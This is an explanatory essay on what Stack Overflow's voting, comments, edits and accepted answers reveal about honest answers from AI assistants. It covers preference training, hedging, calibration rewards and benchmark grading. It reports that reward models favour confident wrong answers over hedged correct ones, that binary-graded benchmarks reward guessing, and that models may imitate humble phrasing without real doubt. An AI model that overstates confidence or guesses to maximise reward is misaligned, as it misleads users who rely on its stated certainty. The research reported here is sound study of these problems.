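# What hedging, correction and voting on technical Q&A forums show about honest answers from AI assistants

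## How forum answers are checked and how assistants are trained

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers publicly ask and answer technical questions. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky created it in 2008, and by mid-2025 it held more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Many programmers now ask an AI assistant instead, a language model that replies in a private chat, and the forum has become much less active. Both give wrong answers, but on the forum strangers can vote a wrong answer down, post a warning under it, rewrite it or post a better one, sometimes years later. An assistant's answer mostly stays in the chat, and how the model answers depends heavily on what its developers rewarded during training. In the simplest kind of training, that reward comes from an immediate judgment of a single answer.

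In an invented example, a programmer asks how to load a settings file with a certain library, which is then at version 2. Someone posts Answer A, a single line of code, and within an hour the asker has tried it and accepted it. It later collects 30 upvotes. Two years later, someone comments under it that the line has been unsafe since version 3 of the library, because it runs any code an attacker has hidden in the file. Another member then posts Answer B, which correctly uses a safer function. B has 5 upvotes, and nobody has edited A.

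*RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) reproduces a real thread that went this way. A Python answer from January 2011 relied on the module `compiler`. In December 2018 a commenter pointed out that Python 3 had deprecated the module, and named the replacement. The code in the answer didn't change until September 2022, so the outdated line stayed on the same page as the warning for more than three and a half years.

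### Votes, points and privileges

An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so if nobody has downvoted A, its score is 30 and B's is 5. *Good Question!* (2026), an experiment that gave upvotes to randomly chosen questions on the site, says that a vote helps decide how prominently the site ranks a post and adds to the author's reputation. Reputation is a running total of points that unlocks privileges and that other members read as a sign of expertise. Some of A's 30 voters may have run the line under version 2, where it was fine, but the score doesn't show when each vote was cast, so a later reader can't separate their votes from the rest.

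The accepted mark comes from one person, the asker, who can give it to one answer. The site's own account of it, which *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019) quotes, is modest: the asker received "an answer that worked for him or her personally". The same passage warns that askers may not move the mark when a better answer comes along. In the invented thread the mark on A records that one line of code ran on one machine, within an hour of the question. (It probably also brought A some of its later votes, judging by earlier research that *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) reviews.)

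*Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (May, Wachs and Hannak, 2018) has the fullest list of point values, compiled for a study of who gains reputation and how. One of those values, for an upvote on a question, has since changed. According to Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019), the site at first gave equal points for upvotes on questions and answers, cut the points for question upvotes to five after three years, and restored them to ten in November 2019, with retroactive effect. The table gives a year for each value because the site can change the values at any time.

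| Event | Change in reputation | Given by | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote on an answer | +10 to its author | Stack Overflow | 2019 |
| Upvote on a question | +10 to its author | *Good Question!* | 2026 |
| Asker accepts an answer | +15 to its author, +2 to the asker | May and colleagues | 2018 |
| Downvote on an answer | −2 to its author, −1 to the voter | May and colleagues | 2018 |
| Reviewers approve a suggested edit | +2 to the editor, up to 1,000 in all | May and colleagues | 2018 |

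On these values, A has earned its author 315 points and B has earned its author 50. Downvotes would do little to close the gap. Thirty of them would bring A's score down to zero but take only 60 points from its author, leaving 255. Each of the thirty downvoters would also lose a point. So the score can track a change of opinion fairly quickly, if people vote, while reputation mostly reflects earlier upvotes.

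The rules on who may vote or comment have changed recently. Members normally need 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote. In its November 2025 news post, Stack Overflow (2025) announced that it was expanding access to voting through "free votes", which newcomers can cast before reaching those thresholds. It had first tried them as an experiment, partly to teach new members how voting works. It is unclear from the announcement whether a free vote changes the author's reputation as a normal vote does, so the arithmetic above may not apply to every vote on a newer answer.

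Stack Overflow used to require 50 points to comment, so a newcomer could post a whole answer but could not leave a one-line warning under someone else's. In October 2025 it opened commenting, threaded replies and comment upvoting to all registered users (*A new look for comments*, 2025). Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) says that such barriers once helped against spam and bad actors but now keep out new members who have something to add. The change matters quite a lot for the invented thread, because the person who discovers that A is unsafe may well be someone who has never posted before and has just spent an afternoon on the problem.

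Shanto and colleagues explain in their description of the site that comments can't be downvoted and don't affect anyone's reputation. The member who warned about version 3 therefore gained no points for commenting, and A's author lost none.

An edit changes the answer itself. Authors can edit their own posts at once. According to Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, members with at least 2,000 points can also edit anyone's post directly, and everybody else can suggest an edit, which waits in a queue for reviewers. It generally takes two approvals to apply a suggested edit and two rejections to discard it, and a reviewer who finds it useful but incomplete can improve it first. The commenter in the invented thread could have suggested adding "only for versions before 3" to the top of A. For every edit, the site stores the earlier version,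 the time and the editor's name. This revision history lets a reader see that A once contained different advice and when it was changed.

When someone asks a question that is already on the site, experienced members can vote to close the new one as a duplicate and treat the existing one as the master copy (summarised in *Negative Results of Image Processing for Identifying Duplicate Questions on Stack Overflow*, 2024). This keeps votes and corrections on one page. The risk is that, in the invented thread, a programmer who starts with version 3 and asks how to load a settings file may have her question closed and be sent to the page where A has the check mark.

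B can still overtake A in votes. Stack Overflow (2026) awards its Populist badge for a question's top-scoring answer when that answer has more than twice the score of an accepted answer scoring above 10. Some of these answers replace solutions that have gone out of date. B has a score of 5 and would need 61 to qualify. Across the site, 21 members earned the badge in February 2026, which suggests that overtaking by this much is uncommon. B could, however, pass A by a single vote without earning the badge.

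### Honest and correct are different things

These mechanisms act on answers that are wrong, or that somebody thinks are wrong. Honesty is a separate matter, and a technical answer can count as honest if it meets four conditions:

1. Its author believes it.
2. It shows how sure the author is.
3. It names its limits, such as the versions of the software for which it holds.
4. Someone corrects it when it turns out to be wrong.

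Answer A does well on the first two. Its author had good reason to believe that the line worked, so saying so without hedging was fair at the time. A is weaker on the third because it names no version. Its author could not have foreseen what version 3 would do, but adding "tested on version 2" would have given every later reader a reason to check. A fails on the fourth, since the comment has been there for a while and the code has not changed. The site's members are as responsible for this last failure as the author, since any of them could have fixed the code and the author may have left the site years ago.

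Whether an answer is correct is a separate question from whether it is honest. A was correct when its author wrote it and is incorrect now, but that does not make its author dishonest. Someone else might paste in code he has never run, write "this definitely works", and happen to be right. His answer is correct but fails the first two conditions. A third person might write that she thinks a certain function is safe but that she has only tried it on her own files. If the function turns out to be unsafe, her answer was still honest.

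Honesty matters to a reader who wants working code mostly because she often cannot tell whether the code is right, which is why she asked. If the answer includes any doubts and limits, she knows what to check before she relies on it.

Developers of AI assistants have instead counted accuracy as part of honesty. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats accuracy as the most basic part. It also includes calibration, which means that an assistant claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Including accuracy is practical because checking a fact is much easier than establishing what a language model believes, or whether "believes" is the right word. (A rough stand-in for belief is whether the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded and nobody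 hints at the reply they would like.) The drawback is that a lucky guess in a confident tone can pass for an honest answer.

Askell and colleagues also described a problem specific to models, writing that it is not enough for an assistant to imitate what a humble and honest expert would be expected to say. Forum authors often write "I haven't tried this on the new version", which tells readers what the author has not tested. A model can produce the same sentence because such sentences are common in its training text, even when it has not tried the code on any version.

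### From raw text to a rewarded answer

Training an assistant starts with pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and have the model predict it piece by piece. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. Askell and colleagues trained on 400 billion such pieces. Most came from web pages and books, and about a tenth were Python code. Current models also train on forum threads. In an October 2026 post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community wrote that AI developers use its content to train and improve models. Pretraining rewards likely text, so if thousands of web pages contain the line from Answer A, that line is a good prediction whether or not it is safe.

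The next ingredient is a judgment about which answers are better. Askell and colleagues showed people two responses from the model and typically asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. Two answers to one question, with a label for the better one, make a preference pair. (Forum votes can supply such pairs as well, at some cost in meaning.)

People cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers use the pairs to train a second model, the preference model or reward model, which gives any answer a number. Write r(A) and r(B) for the numbers that it gives to two answers. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring A is

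P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two numbers are equal, the chance that people choose A is one half. If A's number is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the numbers until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between the numbers, which reflects everything that influenced the raters, such as whether the code looked right, how clear the explanation was and how confident it sounded. There is no separate number for honesty unless developers collect labels for it.

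Askell and colleagues compared preference models with imitation of good examples. Preference models did much better on tasks with many levels of quality, such as writing summaries. There was little difference when the data had only two levels, such as code that passes or fails its tests. This is a reason to rank answers when quality comes in degrees, but it doesn't show whether the rankings are correct.

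The last step is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The assistant receives a prompt x and writes an answer y. The preference model gives the pair a score r(x, y), and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise the assistant may learn to write strange text that happens to score highly.

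Single-turn training is the simplest form of this kind of training. It rewards one response to one prompt, based on an immediate judgment that takes no account of later events. Askell and colleagues call it "bandit-type", after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine on which each pull pays out and is over. Training is still single-turn when the prompt contains a long conversation, as long as the reward depends only on the next response. For example, a rater might compare A with a longer, safer answer in the week the question was asked. Both run, so she reasonably picks A because it is shorter. When version 3 comes out, forum users can comment under A, but the preference pair has no place for comments and still records A as the winner. Unless someone relabels or discards the pair, training on it will keep favoring A.

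### How far practice has moved by 2026

Developers of current assistants have also added at least three kinds of training that take later events into account, although companies publish little about how much they use each one.

In multi-turn training, the reward can depend on a whole conversation. When a real or simulated user reports that the code failed, the model can be rewarded for finding and retracting its mistake. This resembles the exchange under a forum answer, but takes only a few minutes.

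Other rewards come from tests. The training system runs the model's code and gives a reward if it passes, so a rater who likes the look of A can't affect the result. But A would still pass tests written for version 2. A test that runs version 3 on a file with hidden code would fail it, but whoever writes that test has to know about the danger first, and forum users learned of it from a comment.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, reading error messages and documentation, and changing its code before anyone judges the result. It may well look up the library's current version, find the warning and never write A. In the post that Slashdot quotes, the forum's company also announces a beta of Stack Overflow for Agents, an exchange where agents share knowledge and verify solutions.

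So assistants in 2026 do learn from some consequences, but training can count only those that arrive before the reward does, usually within minutes or hours, or at most days. The warning about A took two years to arrive. Developers can include such a warning in their next model's training, and an assistant with a search tool can find it today, but neither alerts people who copied the line from an earlier chat.

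Tests also reward correctness, which leaves out most of honesty. Suppose two answers contain the same working code, but one says its author checked it only on version 2 and the other promises that it is safe everywhere. Both would get the same reward from a test.

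## Saying how sure you are

Answer A consists of a line of code, with no mention of how sure its author was or which version he had used. Many forum users include these details, which readers can use to decide what to check. An AI assistant can include them too, although its training may discourage this and its stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

### Kinds of hedge

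A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "I think" or "probably". Some hedges give information about the software, while others mostly soften the tone. In 1998, the linguist Ken Hyland divided the hedges in scientific articles into four kinds, and Mamani Sanchez and Vogel (2013) applied his scheme to technical forums in *IMHO* (short for "in my humble opinion"). The examples below are invented.

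| Kind of hedge | What the writer does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Marks how well the case fits the usual pattern | "Settings files are normally in UTF-8." |
| Reliability | Marks how sure he is | "This line will probably work on version 2." |
| Writer-oriented | Limits his own responsibility for the claim | "Going by the error you posted, the path is wrong." |
| Reader-oriented | Puts a claim he accepts in a form the reader will accept too | "I think you'll find the file needs a header." |

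Attribute and reliability hedges are about the facts, and a reader can act on them by checking the file's encoding or trying the line on a copy. Reader-oriented hedges are mainly about tone. Writer-oriented hedges protect the writer, but they can also help the reader because they often show what a claim is based on. For example, if a hedge shows that the advice about the path relies on the error message, an asker who pasted the wrong message knows to disregard the advice.

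Hedges such as "I think" can express either doubt or politeness. Someone who has maintained a library for ten years may write "I think you need to reinstall it" to be kind to a beginner, while someone who has never installed it may write the same sentence because he is guessing. An editor who wants to remove "I think" from an answer should first work out which the author meant, because deleting a real doubt turns a guess into an assertion under the author's name.

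A hedge in a model's answer may not reflect any fact about the model itself. Askell and colleagues had warned against rewarding models for imitating a humble expert, and researchers still lack a good way to detect such imitation. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which proposes a measure of how far a model's rhetoric exceeds its knowledge, notes that earlier work on language models does not separate performed hesitancy from expressions of real doubt.

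The forum's written advice is mostly about facts. Stack Overflow's *How do I write a good answer?* asks authors to state any limitations, assumptions or simplifications, which would cover "tested on version 2" but hardly "in my humble opinion". Skeet (2009), in *answering technical questions helpfully*, a blog post from the site's first year, wrote that anyone who states something as fact without a disclaimer should have good reason to believe it. If somebody disagrees, the author should produce evidence, such as a benchmark for a claim that one piece of code is faster. If authors follow this rule, readers can take the lack of a hedge as a sign that the author has good reason to believe the statement.

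### Hedges and kudos

People might be reluctant to hedge in their posts if they thought readers would mark them down for it. Mamani Sanchez and Vogel tested a closely related question on a software vendor's customer-support forum, where members can give "kudos" to posts they find useful. Their data contained 172,253 posts, with just over a million sentences.

They wrote a program that searched every sentence for hedges from two lists. The first had 76 first-person phrases, such as "I think" and "AFAIK" (as far as I know), which they used as a rough stand-in for Hyland's reader-oriented hedges. The second had 109 single words and other expressions, such as "seem", "sometimes" and "unclear", which could belong to any of his four kinds. About 62% of the posts (107,134) contained at least one hedge. Expressions from the second list appeared in 101,086 posts and first-person phrases in 34,301.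 About 6,000 posts had hedges from the first list only.

They then grouped the posts by the hedges in them and compared average kudos. They used four measures because there is no obvious way to decide which kind of hedge dominates a post. Some measures were based on which kinds were present, and others on how often each occurred. Posts without any hedge received the fewest kudos. The highest average on any of the measures went to posts that contained both kinds but more of the first-person phrases. Posts with only first-person phrases had the second-lowest average, so "I think" on its own seems to have helped an author little.

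This probably isn't because readers like a personal tone. Mamani Sanchez and Vogel found that posts with more uses of "I" and "my" tended to have fewer kudos.

However, the differences were small, with every group averaging roughly 1.4 to 1.6 kudos per post. The comparison also left out extreme outliers and every post with no kudos, so it can't show whether a hedge helps a post get its first one. Members could give kudos for any reason, and nobody checked whether the posts were correct.

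Length is another problem, because a long post has more room for a hedge and may also be more helpful. The average post here was only about six sentences long. One of the four measures divides the number of hedges by the number of words, but a short post with no hedges still scores zero. The poster's standing could matter too. Higher-ranked members had a larger share of posts with only first-person phrases than the vendor's employees did, and a member's rank depends partly on kudos already received.

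At most, this shows that hedging did not obviously reduce the approval people received on that forum. It might on Stack Overflow, where readers can downvote answers they doubt and the person asking may have several answers to choose from.

### Raters and reward models

The raters who compare answers for AI developers seem to prefer those without hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched four public datasets of preference pairs for "weakeners", which express uncertainty, and "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain". Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Raters picked texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain ones. But they also slightly preferred plain texts to those with strengtheners.

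This gap of about half a percentage point is small, and a bias against hedging is only one way to explain it. Weakly worded answers may also be worse answers. In another part of the same study, Zhou and colleagues gave nine models of 2023 a set of multiple-choice questions and asked them to show how certain they were. Answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time, and answers with strengtheners 53%. If the preference pairs were anything like this, a rater who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more of the hedged texts. (One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its title, so it may not be a pure record of human taste either.)

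The reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these datasets showed a much larger effect. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. If a plain answer and a weakened one had these average scores, the difference of 5.89 would mean, by the formula for preference models given earlier, that a person picks the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than the raters did. Fragments without an answer are unusual inputs for a reward model, so the exact figures should be read with some caution, but they suggest that a mild tendency in the pairs can become a heavy penalty in training.

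When asked to show their certainty, models in the GPT and Llama 2 families used more weakeners than strengtheners before preference training. After it, they used more strengtheners, as one would expect.

Newer reward models have the same trouble. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the OpenAssistant model and four much more recent ones near the top of a public ranking. They avoided the problem of hedged answers being worse by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the words around it, so that "The answer is 12" became "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12." They argue that a good reward model which can do the task should rank the four possible replies in this order:

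correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models put the end of the list in the wrong order, significantly preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6%. This second fault is more serious, because an assistant trained on such scores can score higher by replacing a correct answer that expresses doubt with a wrong one that doesn't. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models express doubt, cites another 2025 test in which a reward model and a language model trained directly on preferences both preferred high-certainty replies.

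Fein and colleagues also found a fairly cheap correction. A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then computes its score from that list. They averaged the lists for many hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without hedges, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of each new answer's list that lies along p:

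h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here α is the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part completely. The model then scores h′ instead of h. With this correction, each model tended to score the direct reply higher on questions where it had ranked the bare answers correctly, and the hedged reply higher where it had ranked them wrongly. So the models did contain some information about their own reliability, which the general bias against hedges had hidden. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

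The strength has to be chosen carefully. In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well each reward model's preferred label matched its correctness. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength but was close to zero at one and a half times that strength. For another, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength but dropped to 0.10 at full strength. These results all come from questions with known answers and reward models that anyone can download. Large companies' internal models could be better or worse, and the companies rarely publish enough to tell.

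### When guessing pays

A scoring rule can discourage doubt even if nobody dislikes the sound of it. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If your answer has a chance p of being right, the average gain from giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, L is 0 and any chance at all makes guessing worthwhile. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the calculation round. They choose the confidence t above which they want a model to answer, and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3, and for 90% it is 9. (The 2025 text prints 2 for the middle one, which is a slip.)

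Most tests of language models penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model writes a software fix that either passes the tests or fails. On such a benchmark, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know". Developers use the results to decide which models and training methods to keep, so the incentive to guess extends to model development.

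Stack Overflow does charge for errors, though not much: a downvote takes 2 points from the author, against the 10 that an upvote brings. Assume for the moment that a right answer draws an upvote exactly as often as a wrong one draws a downvote. Then answering pays when

10p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 1/6, or about 17%. In the terms used above, L is 2/10. Someone who cares only about points should therefore post an answer that he expects to be wrong four times out of five.

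The break-even depends heavily on this assumption, which could be wrong in either direction. If a right answer would also be accepted, it brings another 15 points, and the break-even falls to 2/27, or about 7%. Readers may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong, or not want to lose a point of their own by downvoting it, which would lower the break-even too. But a blatant error might draw many downvotes. If wrong answers drew k downvotes for every upvote that a right answer draws, the break-even would be 2k/(10 + 2k), which reaches 50% when k is 5 and 75% when k is 15.

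People on the forum have reasons to stay quiet that don't show up in points. Writing an answer takes time, and being wrong in public is embarrassing. Staying quiet is also easy and usually harmless, because somebody else may know the answer. An assistant, by contrast, is the only one asked and has to produce some reply. If it learned from forum threads how people respond to hard questions, it mostly saw people who thought they had an answer, because the programmers who read a question and moved on don't appear in the thread.

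Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would probably not be enough to prevent false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) shows mathematically that pretraining pushes models towards some false statements even when the text contains no errors and many admissions of ignorance. The effect is strongest for facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in the text. The paper uses birthdays as its example, but a setting explained in a single forum thread would be similar.

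They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worthwhile, as students do in exams with negative marking. They tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple remedy for false answers, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and right answers, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

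Without it, the models still guessed too much. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, although the rules were in the question. Each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. This is fairly strong evidence that stating a penalty at test time does not undo what training has taught. A large enough penalty during training might undo it.

### Rewarding stated confidence

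A penalty for errors only influences whether an author answers. It does not distinguish an author who is 76% sure from one who is 99% sure, though on a forum the two would want to post the same code with different warnings. To reward the warning, a scoring rule has to depend on the stated confidence as well as the answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

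R = c − (q − c)²

An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

Suppose that the answer has a chance p of being right. With probability p the reward is 1 − (q − 1)², and with probability 1 − p it is −q². Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives the average reward:

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The model's choice of q affects only the second term, which is a negative square, so the average score is highest when q equals p and that term is zero. Overstating and understating confidence by the same amount lower the average score equally. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 60% scores 0.36 on average, 100% scores 0.20, and 0% scores 0.

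For the answerer, p is the chance it gives its own answer of being right, so it expects the highest reward from reporting that chance honestly. If its estimate is badly off, an honest report will still be wrong, but over many questions the answerer gets more reward when its estimates match how often its answers are right.

The first term, p², gives the model a reason to answer correctly. If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the reward for correctness added, this earns 0, while any answer with some chance of being right earns more. If the model states its confidence honestly, it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

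Some rules that reward honest forecasts lack this property. The logarithmic score also makes an honest q the best choice, but its penalties have no upper limit. Combined with the same point for correctness, it would give an honest 50% answer 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, which is less than the 0 for deliberate nonsense.

Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, with training that used the formula above. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is called the expected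 calibration error, and a perfect score is 0.

| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error on it | Accuracy on six other tasks | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37. The two figures add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed to be certain about almost everything. Training with the Brier score reduced the error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On mathematics problems the error fell less, from 0.26 to 0.10.

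The results on other tasks matter more for an assistant, because users ask about many subjects. Ordinary training made calibration on those tasks worse than it had been before any training, and the Brier reward made it about twice as good. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 percentage points. If such a model gives 90% confidence for an answer about an unfamiliar library, the chance that the answer is right could easily be around 70%.

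This kind of reward can also only be calculated if it is known at the time of training whether the answer is right. In the week somebody wrote Answer A, a stated confidence of 99% would have rightly earned almost the full reward. The reward would not have increased if the answer had included "tested on version 2", which would have helped later readers more than the percentage. A percentage only shows how sure the author is, so the limits of an answer have to be stated in words, and someone has to decide how much to reward those words.

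### Hedges in the wrong place

A hedge is useful only if it leads readers to check the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities, along with the first words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, and let them either rely on Marvin or look the answer up. Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with something like "I'm certain", and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it began with an expression of doubt. But they also relied on plain replies nearly 90% of the time. In effect, they applied Skeet's rule to a machine that didn't follow it, since the models in the study expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers unless asked to.

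In a 50-round game, new participants saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen correctly. When Marvin hedged all the wrong answers and no others, they chose correctly 97% of the time. For another group, Marvin began five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds with expressions of certainty. This group chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the next 30, although Marvin was by then perfectly calibrated. For a third group, Marvin instead hedged five correct answers. This group did worse at first, at 66%, but then recovered to 98%. With 25 people in each group, these results are imprecise, but they suggest that users forgive needless doubt sooner than false confidence.

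They can only forgive it if they find out it was needless. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a study without that feedback. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who cannot see the board describes a piece, and an AI picks one from 24 similar pieces and places it. 210 new participants read the conversations from the person's side and decided after each placement whether to accept it, undo it or ask for more information. Only about 36% of the placements were correct.

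Each participant saw either one version of the AI's messages or the original messages with the board visible. The table leaves out the group that saw the board.

| Messages that participants saw | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
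| With the description, and hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Precise descriptions helped a good deal even without hedging, because readers could compare them with what they had asked for. Well-placed hedges helped further, but the experimenters decided where to put them by looking at the correct answers, which an assistant in real use can't do.

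The last row is the realistic case. Poelitz and colleagues asked the AI how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever it spread the probability widely across the pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong placements and 13 correct ones, so 69% of the hedges were on wrong placements. Hedges added at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all placements were wrong.

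People accepted the 13 correct placements that received a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw the same messages with descriptions but no hedges. The drop is large, but it comes from very few placements, and Poelitz and colleagues report it without a statistical test. Overall, the difference between the second and fourth rows in how well people told right from wrong could be due to chance. So the study doesn't establish that poorly placed hedges are worse than none, but it gives little reason to expect them to help.

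The wrong placements the AI failed to hedge may have become slightly more convincing. Participants accepted 62% of them, compared with 56% when no message contained a hedge. This too could be chance, but you would expect it from Skeet's rule, because a reader who has seen the AI admit doubt about some placements may assume it has checked the others.

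## What votes and accepted answers measure

A reader who can't judge an answer from its wording can look at its score and whether the asker accepted it. Researchers and forum users often treat both as proxies for quality. But voters and askers want different things from an answer and decide at different times, and few of them have checked it thoroughly.

### One asker and many readers

Askers mostly accept an answer early. The preprint of *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) covers 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that grew out of Stack Overflow. The first answer to a question took a median of 2.77 hours to arrive, and the answer the asker eventually accepted took 4.47 hours. Acceptance typically follows within a day, according to earlier research cited in *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript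 Answers* (Omondiagbe, Licorish and MacDonell, 2019). In that time the asker can run the code on the problem at hand, but can't yet know how it will behave under the next version of the library.

Readers can infer very little from the lack of an accepted answer. Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli (2019), in *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites*, report that about 7 million Stack Overflow questions, roughly half of the total at the time, had no accepted answer, though about 4.7 million of these had answers. Some of those answers were bad, but askers, especially novices, also forget to mark the one that worked.

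The score adds up the opinions of everyone who has voted since the answer appeared, which may be many people over many years. The published version of *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) suggests that askers want whatever solves their own problem, while voters may prefer a more general and informative answer.

In the preprint, Burghardt and colleagues give a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and whether the asker accepted it, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences between questions may partly explain why it is so low. The accepted answer to an obscure question may have a score of 1, while an unaccepted answer to a famous one has 200. If the calculation pooled answers from many questions, cases like this would lower the correlation even if askers and voters agreed on every question.

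### Why the accepted answer lost its place at the top

Until September 2021, Stack Overflow pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page, whatever its score. By default, it now sorts all answers by score, including the accepted one. Members had asked for this change since 2013, and the company made it as part of a project on outdated answers, because the pin let one person's early choice keep an old answer above a newer one that later readers preferred.

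Some members had doubts. One pointed out that the asker has the problem and so has the best reason to try the code, while strangers often upvote an answer that merely looks convincing. Another proposed a compromise, using the mark only to order answers with equal scores. On its other sites, the company kept the pin as the default and let each community ask to remove it. The mathematics, physics and Unix communities did so, but Super User, a site for computer users, kept it.

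In the invented thread, the change makes no difference. Answer A has a score of 30 and B has 5, so A stays on top with or without the pin. Removing the pin only helps when voters have already put the newer answer ahead, and for that they have to read far enough down the page to find it. (The forum data in the studies below all come from before the change, so an accepted answer in them normally had first place as well as the mark.)

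### Early answers and high positions

An early answer has more time to collect votes. Its votes then move it up the page, where more people read it and can vote for it. Calefato and colleagues note that late answers tend to get few upvotes and stay at the bottom even when they are good. This advantage is hard to measure because the answer at the top may also be the best one.

Burghardt and colleagues started with about 35 million votes from August 2009 to September 2014 and kept those on questions that had an accepted answer and at least one other answer. They reconstructed how the page looked just before each vote, and fitted a model that predicted people's choices from twelve features of an answer, such as its length and its author's reputation. The answer's position on the page and its share of the words there had the largest weights. Reputation, links and readability mattered little.

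They fitted the model to votes through 2013 and tested it on votes from 2014. On technical sites with many answers to a question, it could tell a chosen answer from a passed-over one about 90% of the time. A simpler model that used only the answers' order on the page did practically as well.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the site sorts answers by score. If the first voters chose well, the top answer is better and later voters ought to pick it too. Burghardt and colleagues found that page order mattered more when there were more answers, as you would expect if readers were short of time. But they acknowledged in the preprint that they could not fully separate the effect of such shortcuts from the effect of answer quality.

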